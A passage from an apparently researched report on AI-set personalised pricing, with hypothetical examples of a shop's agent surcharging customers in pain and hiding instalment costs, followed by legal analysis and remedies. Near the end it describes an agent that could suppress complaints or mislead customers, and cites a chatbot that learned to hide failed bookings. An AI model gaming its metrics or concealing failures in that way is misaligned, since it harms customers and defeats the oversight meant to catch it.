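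Lord Justice Warby reasoned that under the High Court's test no firm could be sure it was complying. He said a shop selling alcohol could not know which customers were addicted, and no website could know that someone was holding a gun to a customer's head. SBG and Britain's privacy regulator had suggested that consent might be invalid if the firm knew, or should have known, that the customer was vulnerable. Warby rejected that too, partly because courts would then have to investigate both the customer's state of mind and the firm's.

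But he suggested the law might protect vulnerable people in two other ways. If a customer tells a firm about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, ticking a box might not count as "unambiguous" consent. Using a customer's data might also be unfair if the firm knew, or should have known, that the customer's ability to choose was compromised. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks these remarks may allow a new line of argument.

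The health shop's customer is better placed than RTM in one respect, because she told the shop about her difficulties. But Warby's remarks were not part of the decision, so other courts do not have to follow them. Her pain and unpaid rent may also not be enough to cast real doubt on her ability to choose. She might do better to challenge the shop's claim to a legitimate interest. SBG's lawyers accepted that a gambling company could not rely on legitimate interest to market to someone it had reason to know was a problem gambler.

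The Court of Appeal did not decide whether SBG had used RTM's data unfairly, or whether data that reveal a gambling addiction count as health data. RTM has appealed to the UK Supreme Court, which granted permission in part on 28 September 2026 (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). The appeal raises the question of whether consent has a subjective element.

Another family, that of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide, sued Betfair's operator for negligence. The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026. Tupikova (2026) reports in *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* that the court refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care to customers. The ruling also narrows the circumstances in which a court can hold that an operator knew of a customer's disorder, according to Evans (2026) in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows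 route to negligence claims against gambling operators*.

### GoodRx and BetterHelp

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but not most shops. The FTC has instead used its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

In 2023, the FTC brought cases against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and BetterHelp, an online counselling service. It alleged that GoodRx had promised to protect users' health information but passed details of their medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and other companies. GoodRx also made lists of people who had bought certain drugs, such as those for heart disease, and used the lists to show them health advertisements on Facebook.

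BetterHelp had assured people that their sign-up answers would stay private. According to the FTC, it uploaded millions of email addresses to Facebook and used some people's history of therapy to find others like them. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, but GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds.

The BetterHelp case shows how a firm can break the law through carelessness. The FTC alleged that the company left most decisions about its use of Facebook to a junior analyst, a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing and had little training in protecting health data. The FTC did not have to prove that anyone meant harm. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and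 that its benefits do not outweigh.

Both companies had promised privacy and then sent data to outsiders, whereas the health shop used its customer's remark itself. If the shop had told her that it used chats only to answer questions, the FTC could accuse it of deception. If its privacy policy mentioned pricing in the small print, the case for deception would be weaker and the FTC might have to rely on unfairness. In both companies' cases, the FTC alleged that using health information for advertising without clear consent was unfair in itself, but the companies settled, so no court ruled on that argument. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

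Some states give customers more protection. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from other data, so leaving the chat out of the pricing system would not be enough to comply. A company generally needs consent to use such information for anything beyond providing what the customer asked for, and customers can sue.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

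Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing what happened at the health shop. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the exploitation materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

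In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines explaining these conditions. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The guidelines define disability as a long-term impairment, so two nights of back pain would not qualify, though years of it might. Her rent arrears are more likely to qualify under social or economic situation, a category that mainly covers lasting conditions such as extreme poverty but may include temporary ones such as unemployment or "over-indebtedness". One missed payment might not be enough. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, and a court might exclude being in a hurry for the same reason.

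Withholding the coupon may also fail to meet the condition about behaviour. If she would have bought the brace anyway, withholding the coupon made her pay more but did not change what she did. The instalment plan fits the condition better, because she might have refused it if she had understood the total.

Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up. An extra $20 on one purchase seems too little, but fees that push someone further into debt might be enough. The Commission gives the example of insurers charging poorer customers more for the same cover, which leaves them with a heavy financial burden.

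Article 5(1)(a), a neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques, can protect people with other vulnerabilities. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is advertising software that secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. This resembles the health shop's treatment of people in pain, but Article 5(1)(a) also requires significant harm.

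A firm can break Article 5(1)(b) without intending harm, because the article covers a system's effect as well as its objective. Under the guidelines, a system that accidentally learned a bias from its training data does not automatically count as exploiting the people it disadvantages. That changes if the firm knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against people in a vulnerable social or economic situation and is likely to cause them significant harm, but does not correct it. A manager who reads the complaints and leaves the agent running therefore puts the shop in a worse legal position than one who never saw them.

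Both the supplier of an AI system and the firm that uses it can break the ban. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban has applied since February 2025, but enforcement depends on national authorities that have been slow to organise. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

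The Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Those rules could apply to the shop's agent if it did this before offering instalments, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### Unfair selling in the EU and Britain

Ordinary consumer law may help the customer more, because it does not require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, passed in 2005, bans misleading and aggressive selling that is likely to lead customers to make decisions they would not otherwise make.

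In 2013, the Court of Justice held that a travel agency's false claim could be unfair even though the agency had taken proper care. The agency had advertised certain hotels as available only through its brochure. The hotels had agreed to this, but they broke the agreement and let a rival sell rooms too. If the health shop's agent calls an instalment plan a "special deal" when it costs more than other customers pay, the shop can't defend itself by saying that nobody chose those words.

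Aggressive selling is harder to prove because the seller's knowledge can matter. One factor is whether the trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware" and which is serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The agent processed her message, but perhaps no employee read it. If courts required a human to know of the misfortune, a firm could protect itself by having software handle all its customers.

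Britain's CMA, by contrast, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The guidance also concerns responsibility for what an agent does, which leaves some room to argue about whether the firm "knows" what the agent has read.

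Britain replaced its version of the EU rules in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under the new law, customers can count as vulnerable because of their health or circumstances, which fits this customer better than the AI Act's categories do. The law also lets the CMA fine firms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

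The CMA's guidance says that prices shown in marketing should include all unavoidable charges, and that any offer or price reduction should be genuine. A compulsory instalment fee that appeared only after the customer had agreed would probably break the first rule. A late fee is a less clear case, because the customer could avoid it by paying on time. The CMA also tells firms to fix problems especially quickly when an agent deals with vulnerable customers.

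None of this clearly covers the missing coupon. The shop showed her a true price and she accepted it. Consumer law generally lets a shop charge people different amounts, although the EU requires sellers to disclose some personalised prices.

### Where discrimination law covers prices

In the United States, disparate impact law is strongest for housing and credit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can sue over housing policies that disadvantage a protected group, even without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. They have to identify a policy and show that it caused the difference between groups, not just that the difference exists.

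A software supplier can face such a claim too. SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $2 million to settle a lawsuit that alleged its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. SafeRent had argued that housing law did not apply to it because it was not a landlord, but the court let the case go ahead.

The health shop's instalment plan could count as credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and several other traits, including income from public assistance, but it doesn't list being behind on rent. The customer would have to show that the plan treated her worse because of a protected trait, or that it harmed a protected group more than others.

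The federal government has been trying to end that second kind of claim. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, proposed to stop recognising disparate impact under the credit law. The president's order cannot overturn the Supreme Court's ruling on housing, so tenants can still sue.

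These rules mostly do not apply to ordinary retail prices. The main federal ban on racial discrimination by businesses open to the public covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not most shops. An older law, Section 1981, gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, including purchases. It covers only intentional discrimination, and the customer has to prove that the outcome would have been different if not for her race. If an agent learned to charge more in certain postcodes and nobody at the shop noticed that mostly Asian families lived there, a claim under Section 1981 would probably fail.

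The Americans with Disabilities Act covers shops, though courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. It might help a customer whom the agent charged more because of a chronic back condition. But a customer who sues under the part of the Act that covers shops can win a court order to stop the practice, not compensation.

British law covers more retail prices. The Equality Act 2010 applies to shops and bans indirect discrimination, or disparate impact the firm cannot justify. It also bans treating someone unfavourably because of something that results from a disability, which could include a customer's remark about pain. The shop has a defence if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. EU law bans indirect discrimination by race and sex in the sale of goods, but mostly leaves disability to member states.

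### Who is liable and what someone has to prove

| Law | Does intent matter? | Who can be liable | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | The shop, and a supplier for its own breaches | A breach and, for compensation, harm that it caused. The firm has to prove any consent it relies on |
| FTC Act | No | Shop or supplier, for its own conduct | The FTC has to show deception or substantial, unavoidable harm |
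| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No, the effect is enough | Supplier and deployer | Exploitation of a listed vulnerability, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm |
| EU and British law on unfair selling | No, but awareness can matter for aggressive selling | Mainly the shop | A practice likely to change a customer's decision |
| US housing law | Not for disparate impact | Landlord, and possibly a supplier | A policy that caused a gap between protected groups |
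| US Section 1981 | Yes | The shop | A different outcome if not for the customer's race |
| British Equality Act | No, but knowledge can matter for disability | The shop | A disadvantage linked to a protected trait, which the shop then has to justify |

A firm that took reasonable care may still have to pay compensation under the GDPR. The Court of Appeal pointed out in RTM's case that the GDPR has no defence of reasonable care. A firm avoids paying only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for what happened.

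A shop that has to pay compensation may try to recover the money from the company that supplied its agent. Customers will find it harder to claim from the supplier directly. New EU rules on defective products, which take effect on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its producer liable without proof of fault. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as an overcharge. Customers would also have to show that the agent was defective, even though it may have done exactly what its producer promised.

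Small losses are another obstacle. Few people would go to court over $20, though a group might. As of October 2026, the UK Supreme Court had yet to decide in *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) whether British privacy claims must reach a minimum level of seriousness. The case concerns 432 current and former police officers whose pension statements went to out-of-date addresses. A high threshold could rule out claims by customers who each lost a few dollars.

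Regulators can act without waiting for such claims, but many firms seem to take the risk. *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (Swansea University, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of online gambling sites licensed in Britain were breaching the GDPR.

Finally, the customer needs evidence of how the agent set her terms. Under a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a firm that makes an automated decision with a significant effect on someone has to explain in understandable terms which of that person's data it used and how. It cannot just hand over a formula or refuse because the method is a trade secret. A court or regulator can look at the secret material and decide how much the customer may see. The health shop's customer might get such an explanation for the instalment plan, but probably not for the missing coupon.

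## Whether to disclose, forbid or constrain personalised prices

Laws that might protect a customer are of little use to her if she cannot find out how an agent set her price. Some lawmakers want shops to tell customers when a price is personal, and others want to forbid personal prices. A firm can also build limits into its own agent without waiting for a law. Examples A and B are a good test of these remedies because the customers in them were failed in different ways. The people in pain knew their price but could not wait for a better one, while the people short of money misjudged what they would pay.

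### New York's label

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display a notice in capital letters: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Labelling personalised prices lets customers keep any discounts and decide for themselves whether to accept the price, try another shop or come back in a private browser window. It also suits a practice whose effects are uncertain, because personalised prices can continue if they help more people than they hurt, as they may have done among Prague's cab riders.

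The National Retail Federation, which represents American shops, sued before the law took effect. It argued that the state was forcing its members to express a "misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion", violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. New York replied that the sentence stated a plain fact about the price. In October 2025, a federal court agreed with the state and dismissed the case (Orrick, 2025).

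The court distinguished between requiring disclosure and restricting speech, which matters for bans too. According to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*, a state that makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts needs only a reasonable connection between the notice and its aim of preventing deception, but a state that restricts what a business tells its customers must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and does not go too far. The retailers appealed. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports the state in that appeal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the retailers (*National Retail Federation v. James*, 2025).

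In Example A, the label would do little to help the woman with back pain. The same label would appear beside her $60 price and someone else's $40 price, so she would not learn from it that she was paying more. Nor would she learn which data the shop had used. She could get the lower price by opening a new chat and asking about the brace without mentioning her pain, but she would first have to guess that mentioning it had raised the price.

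Even if some customers in pain guess and get the brace for $40, the shop would still earn more from its two prices than from a single price of $47.50, unless more than five in eight of those customers did so.

Selective coupons make the label even less useful, because the shop could argue that only the coupon is personalised. It would then show the label to the people getting the discount but not to the woman paying full price.

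### What the FTC would have shops disclose

Under the FTC's draft policy of 19 August 2026, sellers should disclose more than New York's label does. Where customers expect everyone to see the same price, a seller should disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and using what types of data. Telling a customer only that a price is "specially selected" would probably mislead them. An acceptable notice might explain that the price depends on the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases through the same account.

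The FTC has no power to ban all personalised pricing, so it has to show that concealing it is deceptive or unfair. Its argument about deception starts from the customer's reasonable belief that anyone else who opened the product page would see the same price. If the seller knows this is false and doesn't say so, the customer loses the chance to avoid the higher price, so the omission affects what they do. This reasoning could also cover a withheld coupon, because the woman would reasonably assume that other shoppers were paying $60 too.

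The FTC argues that the secrecy can also be unfair, because customers cannot reasonably avoid a higher price that they do not know about. It adds that personalised prices could provide any benefits they have without being secret. The agency therefore has to weigh only the benefits of concealment, and can avoid the economists' dispute about total surplus.

The draft compares this with credit. A lender that charges someone more because of a credit report already has to tell them, which lets them correct mistakes in the report. A shopper could similarly dispute a false inference about their income. But the woman had no mistake to correct, because she really was in pain.

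Several of the FTC's examples involve people who can do little with a notice that a price is personalised. A passenger with a life-threatening emergency will pay the higher fare to a medical facility whether or not the app explains it. A guest attending a funeral cannot choose a cheaper weekend. A food-delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave home. A notice would be more useful to a passenger who is charged more because they have no rival ride-hailing app on their phone, since they could install one.

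In a footnote, the FTC declines to say whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the seller fully discloses them. This leaves open how to treat a disclosed personalised fare for a passenger with a medical emergency. Under the agency's own test, a fare the passenger cannot avoid might still be unfair, but the agency would have to weigh its harm against the benefits of personalised pricing itself.

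The draft states how the FTC intends to enforce existing law, and it binds neither the agency nor the courts. The comment period ended in September, and there was no final version by mid-November, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The article also reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked in its comments whether every undisclosed personal price would count as deceptive or only those that make someone pay more. The forum suggested comparing each price with the retailer's real internal baseline, and pointed out that a detailed explanation may not fit on a small screen.

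### Whether notices change what people do

The evidence on notices about personalised pricing is limited and not encouraging. In a laboratory experiment published by the OECD in 2021, with participants in Ireland and Chile, notices did little to help people recognise that a price was personalised and had no clear effect on what they bought. People may also come to dismiss a notice that appears on every website, as the gambler in the Sky Betting case dismissed the cookie banner with one click.

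A notice might still work by embarrassing the seller. A shop that had to print "You are paying $20 more because you told us you are in pain" might drop the surcharge instead. New York's label is too general to have that effect. The FTC's version comes closer, but a seller could satisfy much of it with a bland phrase such as "based on your messages and browsing".

Notices about the total cost have worked better. In an experiment on StubHub, a ticket resale website, customers who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 21 per cent more than those who saw the full price from the start (Tom Blake, Sarah Moshary and colleagues, *Price Salience and Product Choice*, 2021). Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse gave payday borrowers a comparison in dollars of what their loan would cost over time (*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, 2011). Borrowing fell by about 11 per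 cent over the next four months, so most customers kept borrowing much as before.

This kind of notice is the right one for Example B. It could make the shop switch to the plain price of $40, which is more profitable once customers foresee the full $50. But for the shop to gain by switching, the notice would have to raise the total customers expect from $20 to about $47. If it corrected only half of the mistake, customers would expect to pay $35 but really pay $50, and the shop would still make $12.50 per visitor, almost twice what it would earn from the plain price.

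New York's label would not help these customers if the shop made everyone the same offer, because the price would not be personalised.

### Bans in American states and cities

A ban would work even if a customer is too tired to read a notice and find another shop. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Smalley that shoppers have traditionally had the advantage of being "essentially anonymous" when a seller sets its price. A ban would restore that advantage. In Example A, it would also bring back the single price of $47.50, so people in pain would pay $12.50 less and ordinary visitors would pay $7.50 more.

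American bans vary in what they cover. Maryland's applies to food retailers and delivery companies, and Connecticut passed a similar one along with a duty to disclose personalised prices, according to Wilson Sonsini. Neither ban would reach the health shop, because a back brace is not food. On 23 July 2026, New Jersey's governor signed a ban that aims to make groceries more affordable (ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026)). It comes with a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels (PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026)). Those labels make it easy to change a price for everyone in the shop, so the freeze addresses a different concern from the woman's private quote.

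In October 2026, Seattle became the first American city with a ban. California was considering a bill in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported it and explained why in Schwartz (2026), *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. In mid-November, Smalley listed only Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey as states with bans.

New York has two broader bans awaiting signature. The state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in early June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November and has until 31 December to act. New York City's council passed its own bill by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. In early December, the tracking site intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed it as awaiting the signature of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had welcomed the vote. Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law if the mayor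 neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

Both define surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. Personal data include anything that someone could reasonably link to a person or device, so a remark in a chat should count.

| | One Fair Price Act (state) | New York City bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data left out of the ban | Location that customers share for working out trip costs or local supply and demand | Much the same |
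| Discounts allowed | Open to everyone who meets published conditions, such as loyalty members, veterans or teachers | Similar, and loyalty schemes may set tiers by past purchases |
| Other exemptions | Insurance, some credit decisions, prices that other laws require or authorise | Similar |
| Highest penalty | $5,000 for a first violation, then $20,000 or the profit made, if greater | $1,000 per violation |
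| Enforcement | State attorney general | City consumer department |
| Start | 180 days after becoming law | One year after becoming law |

The state act would also stop firms from collecting or sharing personal data to personalise prices, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). This ban could cover a chat model that passes a note about the customer's pain to a separate pricing program. The city bill would let shoppers ask which of their data a business considered and how, so the woman could find out about the surcharge if she thought to ask.

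Customers could not sue under the state act, because legislators removed that right during negotiations. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) asks the governor to restore it. New York City's consumer department also wanted customers to have the right to sue (DCWP's *Advocacy Testimony Intros 891 892 813*), while the technology trade group NetChoice warned that it would lead to speculative lawsuits over vague definitions. The dispute matters for prices that outsiders can hardly see, because a public agency with many other duties may never look at a single health shop.

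Businesses also object to the size of the fines. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* argues that companies that set millions of individual prices could owe astronomical sums, and would drop useful discounts to be safe. Example A supports the arithmetic. With a million visitors, the shop would make 200,000 sales at $60 to people in pain, and fines of $1,000 each could reach $200 million. The shop gains only $6.25 per sale over what it would earn from a single price, so a $1,000 fine would deter it even if the city caught only one such sale in 150. A fine this large can make up for weak detection, but it also gives a cautious firm a reason to avoid anything that looks like a personal price.

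The courts may limit bans. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law that stopped landlords from following rent recommendations from certain software. The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, so the state had to meet the stricter of the two free-speech tests, and called the decision a "close call". The case was about landlords who might be coordinating their rents, not about personal data, but Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, thinks the same reasoning could threaten the One Fair Price Act. A disclosure label is therefore easier to defend in court than a ban, though it would do less for the customer.

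Even a ban that survives in court leaves the agent other ways to raise profit. The agent could charge everyone the same price for each product but still show people in pain the most expensive brace first. A ban also would not stop the offer in Example B if the shop made it to every customer.

Since May 2022, sellers in the EU have had to tell online customers when an automated decision personalised the price, but they do not have to explain how the price was personalised. The European Commission's work programme for 2026 scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the end of the year. Its subjects include personalisation that takes advantage of consumers' vulnerabilities. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal before it became law.

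### The discount problem

Both New York bans exempt loyalty schemes and group discounts, which many customers like and which often help people with little money. But giving some people a discount means charging the rest more than them. It is hard to write an exemption that allows student discounts but doesn't let the health shop list its brace at $60 and withhold coupons from people in pain.

The published conditions in the One Fair Price Act partly achieve this. The health shop could hardly announce a discount for "customers who have not mentioned pain". If it published the $20 code for anyone to use, people in pain would use it too, and everyone would pay $40. The shop would then earn more by dropping the code and charging $47.50.

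A shop can still charge people in pain more if its lower price depends on a condition they cannot meet on the spot. Suppose the lower price is only for members who have bought something before. People with sudden back pain are often new to the shop, so only 20 per cent of them qualify, compared with 80 per cent of ordinary visitors. The shop would then do best to charge members $42.61 and everyone else $54.12, the same two prices it reached earlier by guessing from postcodes and purchases. It would use no health data, and the scheme would look like any other loyalty programme.

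A ban on inflated list prices would not affect the shop in Example A. In the United States it is already deceptive to advertise a discount from a false "regular" price, but the shop's $60 price is real. People in pain are more likely to buy, so 55 per cent of all the shop's customers pay it. The shop would therefore comply with a rule that a good share of customers must pay the list price. The Future of Privacy Forum's baseline price has a similar weakness, since the shop could truthfully give $60 as its baseline and describe $40 as a saving.

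A ban on all targeted discounts would close this gap, but poorer customers who will not pay the common price could no longer buy the brace for $30.

It may help to ask whether a customer could get the discount by requesting it. A student can show a card and a shopper can enter a public code, but nobody can apply for a coupon that an agent sends only to people who seem unlikely to buy without it. A rule based on this test would still permit the members' discount, so a legislature that wanted to protect new customers in a hurry would also have to limit the size of such discounts.

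### A limit on the gap between two prices

A firm or a regulator could limit how much prices differ between customers instead of forbidding any difference. The limit would apply to what people pay after coupons. The agent could still lower prices for ordinary visitors, but only by reducing the surcharge on people in pain. The shop could check compliance without recording who was ill, by comparing the highest and lowest prices it offered for the same brace on the same day.

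| Largest gap allowed | Price for ordinary visitors | Price for visitors in pain | Profit per visitor | Surplus per ordinary visitor | Surplus per visitor in pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $47.50 | $47.50 | $10.08 | $1.30 | $13.78 |
| $5 | $45.63 | $50.63 | $10.63 | $1.72 | $12.19 |
| $10 | $43.75 | $53.75 | $11.02 | $2.20 | $10.70 |
| No limit | $40.00 | $60.00 | $11.33 | $3.33 | $8.00 |

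With a $10 limit on surcharges, the shop keeps three quarters of the extra profit from personalising, because the last few dollars of a surcharge add very little profit. Customers as a whole recover about two fifths of what they lost. This makes a limit easier for a firm to accept than a ban, but people in pain still pay $10 more than others, which is no more justified than before.

Maxime Cohen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei (2022) studied limits on price differences between groups in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*. In their main model, narrowing the gap slightly raised total surplus, but narrowing it a lot could leave total surplus lower than with no limit, because the seller may stop serving the group that had been getting the low price.

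That can happen at the health shop if its other customers are poor. Suppose half of the visitors are in pain and the other half would pay at most $40. With no limit on the difference between the two prices, the shop charges $60 and $30. With a limit of $10, the shop does best by still charging people in pain $60 and raising the price for poorer visitors to at least $50, so none of the poorer visitors buys a brace. A limit of $15 works much better, because the shop then charges about $49 and $34 and both groups still buy. Choosing between the two limits requires knowing what customers would pay, and the shop knows this better than a regulator does.

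The choice of what to equalise also matters. Cohen and colleagues compared equal prices with other standards, such as an equal share of each group buying and equal average surplus, and proved that a seller generally cannot meet more than one of them. Some of those standards favour the surcharge in Example A. At the single price, 52.5 per cent of visitors in pain and 21 per cent of ordinary visitors buy a brace. When the shop charges people in pain $60, the shares become 40 and 33 per cent, so an auditor who checked only whether both groups bought at similar rates would report that the agent had become fairer.

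No limit on visible prices would help in Example B, where the first payment is only $15. The shop would have to limit the total, including the average fees that customers end up paying. This would reduce the harm, but the shop would also have to state the total honestly to prevent the rest. If the average total could not exceed the plain price of $40, customers who still expected to pay $20 would keep buying, and the shop would make $13.33 per visitor. Buyers would break even on average, but half of them would pay more than the brace was worth to them.

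### Keeping a customer's remark out of the price

The shop could let the chat model use the woman's remark to recommend a brace and arrange delivery, and have a separate program set the price without seeing the chat. The shop would then use her remark only for the purpose she had in mentioning the pain. This arrangement is also easier to check than most promises, because an engineer can see what data the pricing program receives.

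Its effect depends on what other data that program has, because other data can serve as a proxy for the remark, as emails did for wealth in the experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues. If postcodes and purchases identify people in pain 95 per cent of the time, a $10 limit would also help. Visitors in pain would see prices at most $9 higher on average than other visitors, instead of $16.

A blanket rule has a drawback, because the agent can also use information about hardship to lower a price. The shop might let the agent use a customer's distress to reduce a price but never to increase it. The man who missed a rent payment could then get a real discount instead of an instalment plan. But customers would soon learn to claim to be poor, and the shop would have to ask for proof or keep the discount small.

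### Testing what vulnerable customers pay

A firm should test the results even if it has removed the remark about pain. It can replay old chats without the remark, much as Jiang and colleagues changed one sentence in each message, to see whether the remark itself affects the price. This test would miss a surcharge that the agent bases on purchases or the time of day, because those stay the same in both versions.

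To find that kind of surcharge, the firm has to compare what different groups of real customers paid. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, already requires British financial firms to monitor whether vulnerable customers get worse results than others. The health shop could use people who mentioned pain in the chat as its test group, and let only its auditors see which customers are in it.

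A shop could detect large price gaps quickly. If the agent worked from postcodes and purchases, the shop should be able to see the average difference of $6.91 in a few dozen records from each group. Detecting harm after the sale takes far more data. To have a good chance of telling a 5 per cent return rate among vulnerable customers from a 4 per cent rate among others, the shop would need about 6,700 orders from each group. If 2 per cent of its customers were vulnerable, it would have to wait for more than 300,000 orders. That is feasible for a retailer the size of those in Tannenbaum's trial but not for a small shop.

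The test also needs a comparison that suits the harm. In Example B, every customer may have had the same offer, so no group would look worse off than another. The firm would have to compare what people expected to pay with what they paid.

### Putting refunds and complaints into the target

If a bad objective causes the harm, the most direct remedy is to change the objective. The shop could subtract refunds and the cost of complaints from the profit that the agent tries to raise. Tannenbaum's sales agent increased revenue while staying within limits on returns, cancellations and complaints, so a firm can increase sales while monitoring for these problems.

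The $8 charge for each complaint was too small to change the agent's behaviour in Example B. The shop would have to subtract at least $20 for every sale before the agent chose the plain price. If only one buyer in ten complained, the charge would have to be $200 per complaint, far more than a manager would get by adding up the cost of answering emails.

An agent may also find it easier to prevent complaints than harm. It could make the complaint form hard to find, or reassure customers until the refund period ended, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to hide failed bookings. Penalising the agent for complaints would not change Example A, because the woman never learns of the surcharge.

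A better measure for Example B would be how much more customers pay than they expected. Just before payment, the shop could ask a random sample of buyers what they expect to pay in total, then compare their answers with the actual amounts. The average buyer expects $20 and pays $50. If the shop subtracted that $30 difference from its profit on each sale, the offer with hidden charges would score zero and the agent would switch to the plain price. Asking the question would cost the shop almost nothing, but someone other than the agent would have to ask it, because the agent might learn to phrase it in a way that produced answers in its favour.

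### Asking a person to approve

A human reviewer would probably reject a plainly worded proposal to charge someone $20 more for being in pain, but the agent makes too many offers for anyone to read. At ten seconds each, checking a million offers would take about 2,800 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Reviewers who have to approve a long stream of decisions also tend to approve them without much scrutiny. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee software, and concluded from the research that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight those policies require.

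People are more useful when they approve rules and exceptions. A manager could decide which data the pricing program may see, how far apart two prices can be, and which kinds of fee the agent may offer. The agent could then send any offer outside those limits to a reviewer, with the reason for it. The best evidence that this can work comes from ZipRecruiter, where a $499 cap set by managers removed most of the estimated loss to customers.

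The managers could choose that cap because they could see the prices and imagine how customers would react. The health shop's weekly report shows profit per visitor but not who paid $60. For a manager there to approve the agent's rules, the report would also need to show the average price paid by customers who had mentioned pain or money trouble, and the manager's bonus would need to depend on more than profit per visitor.
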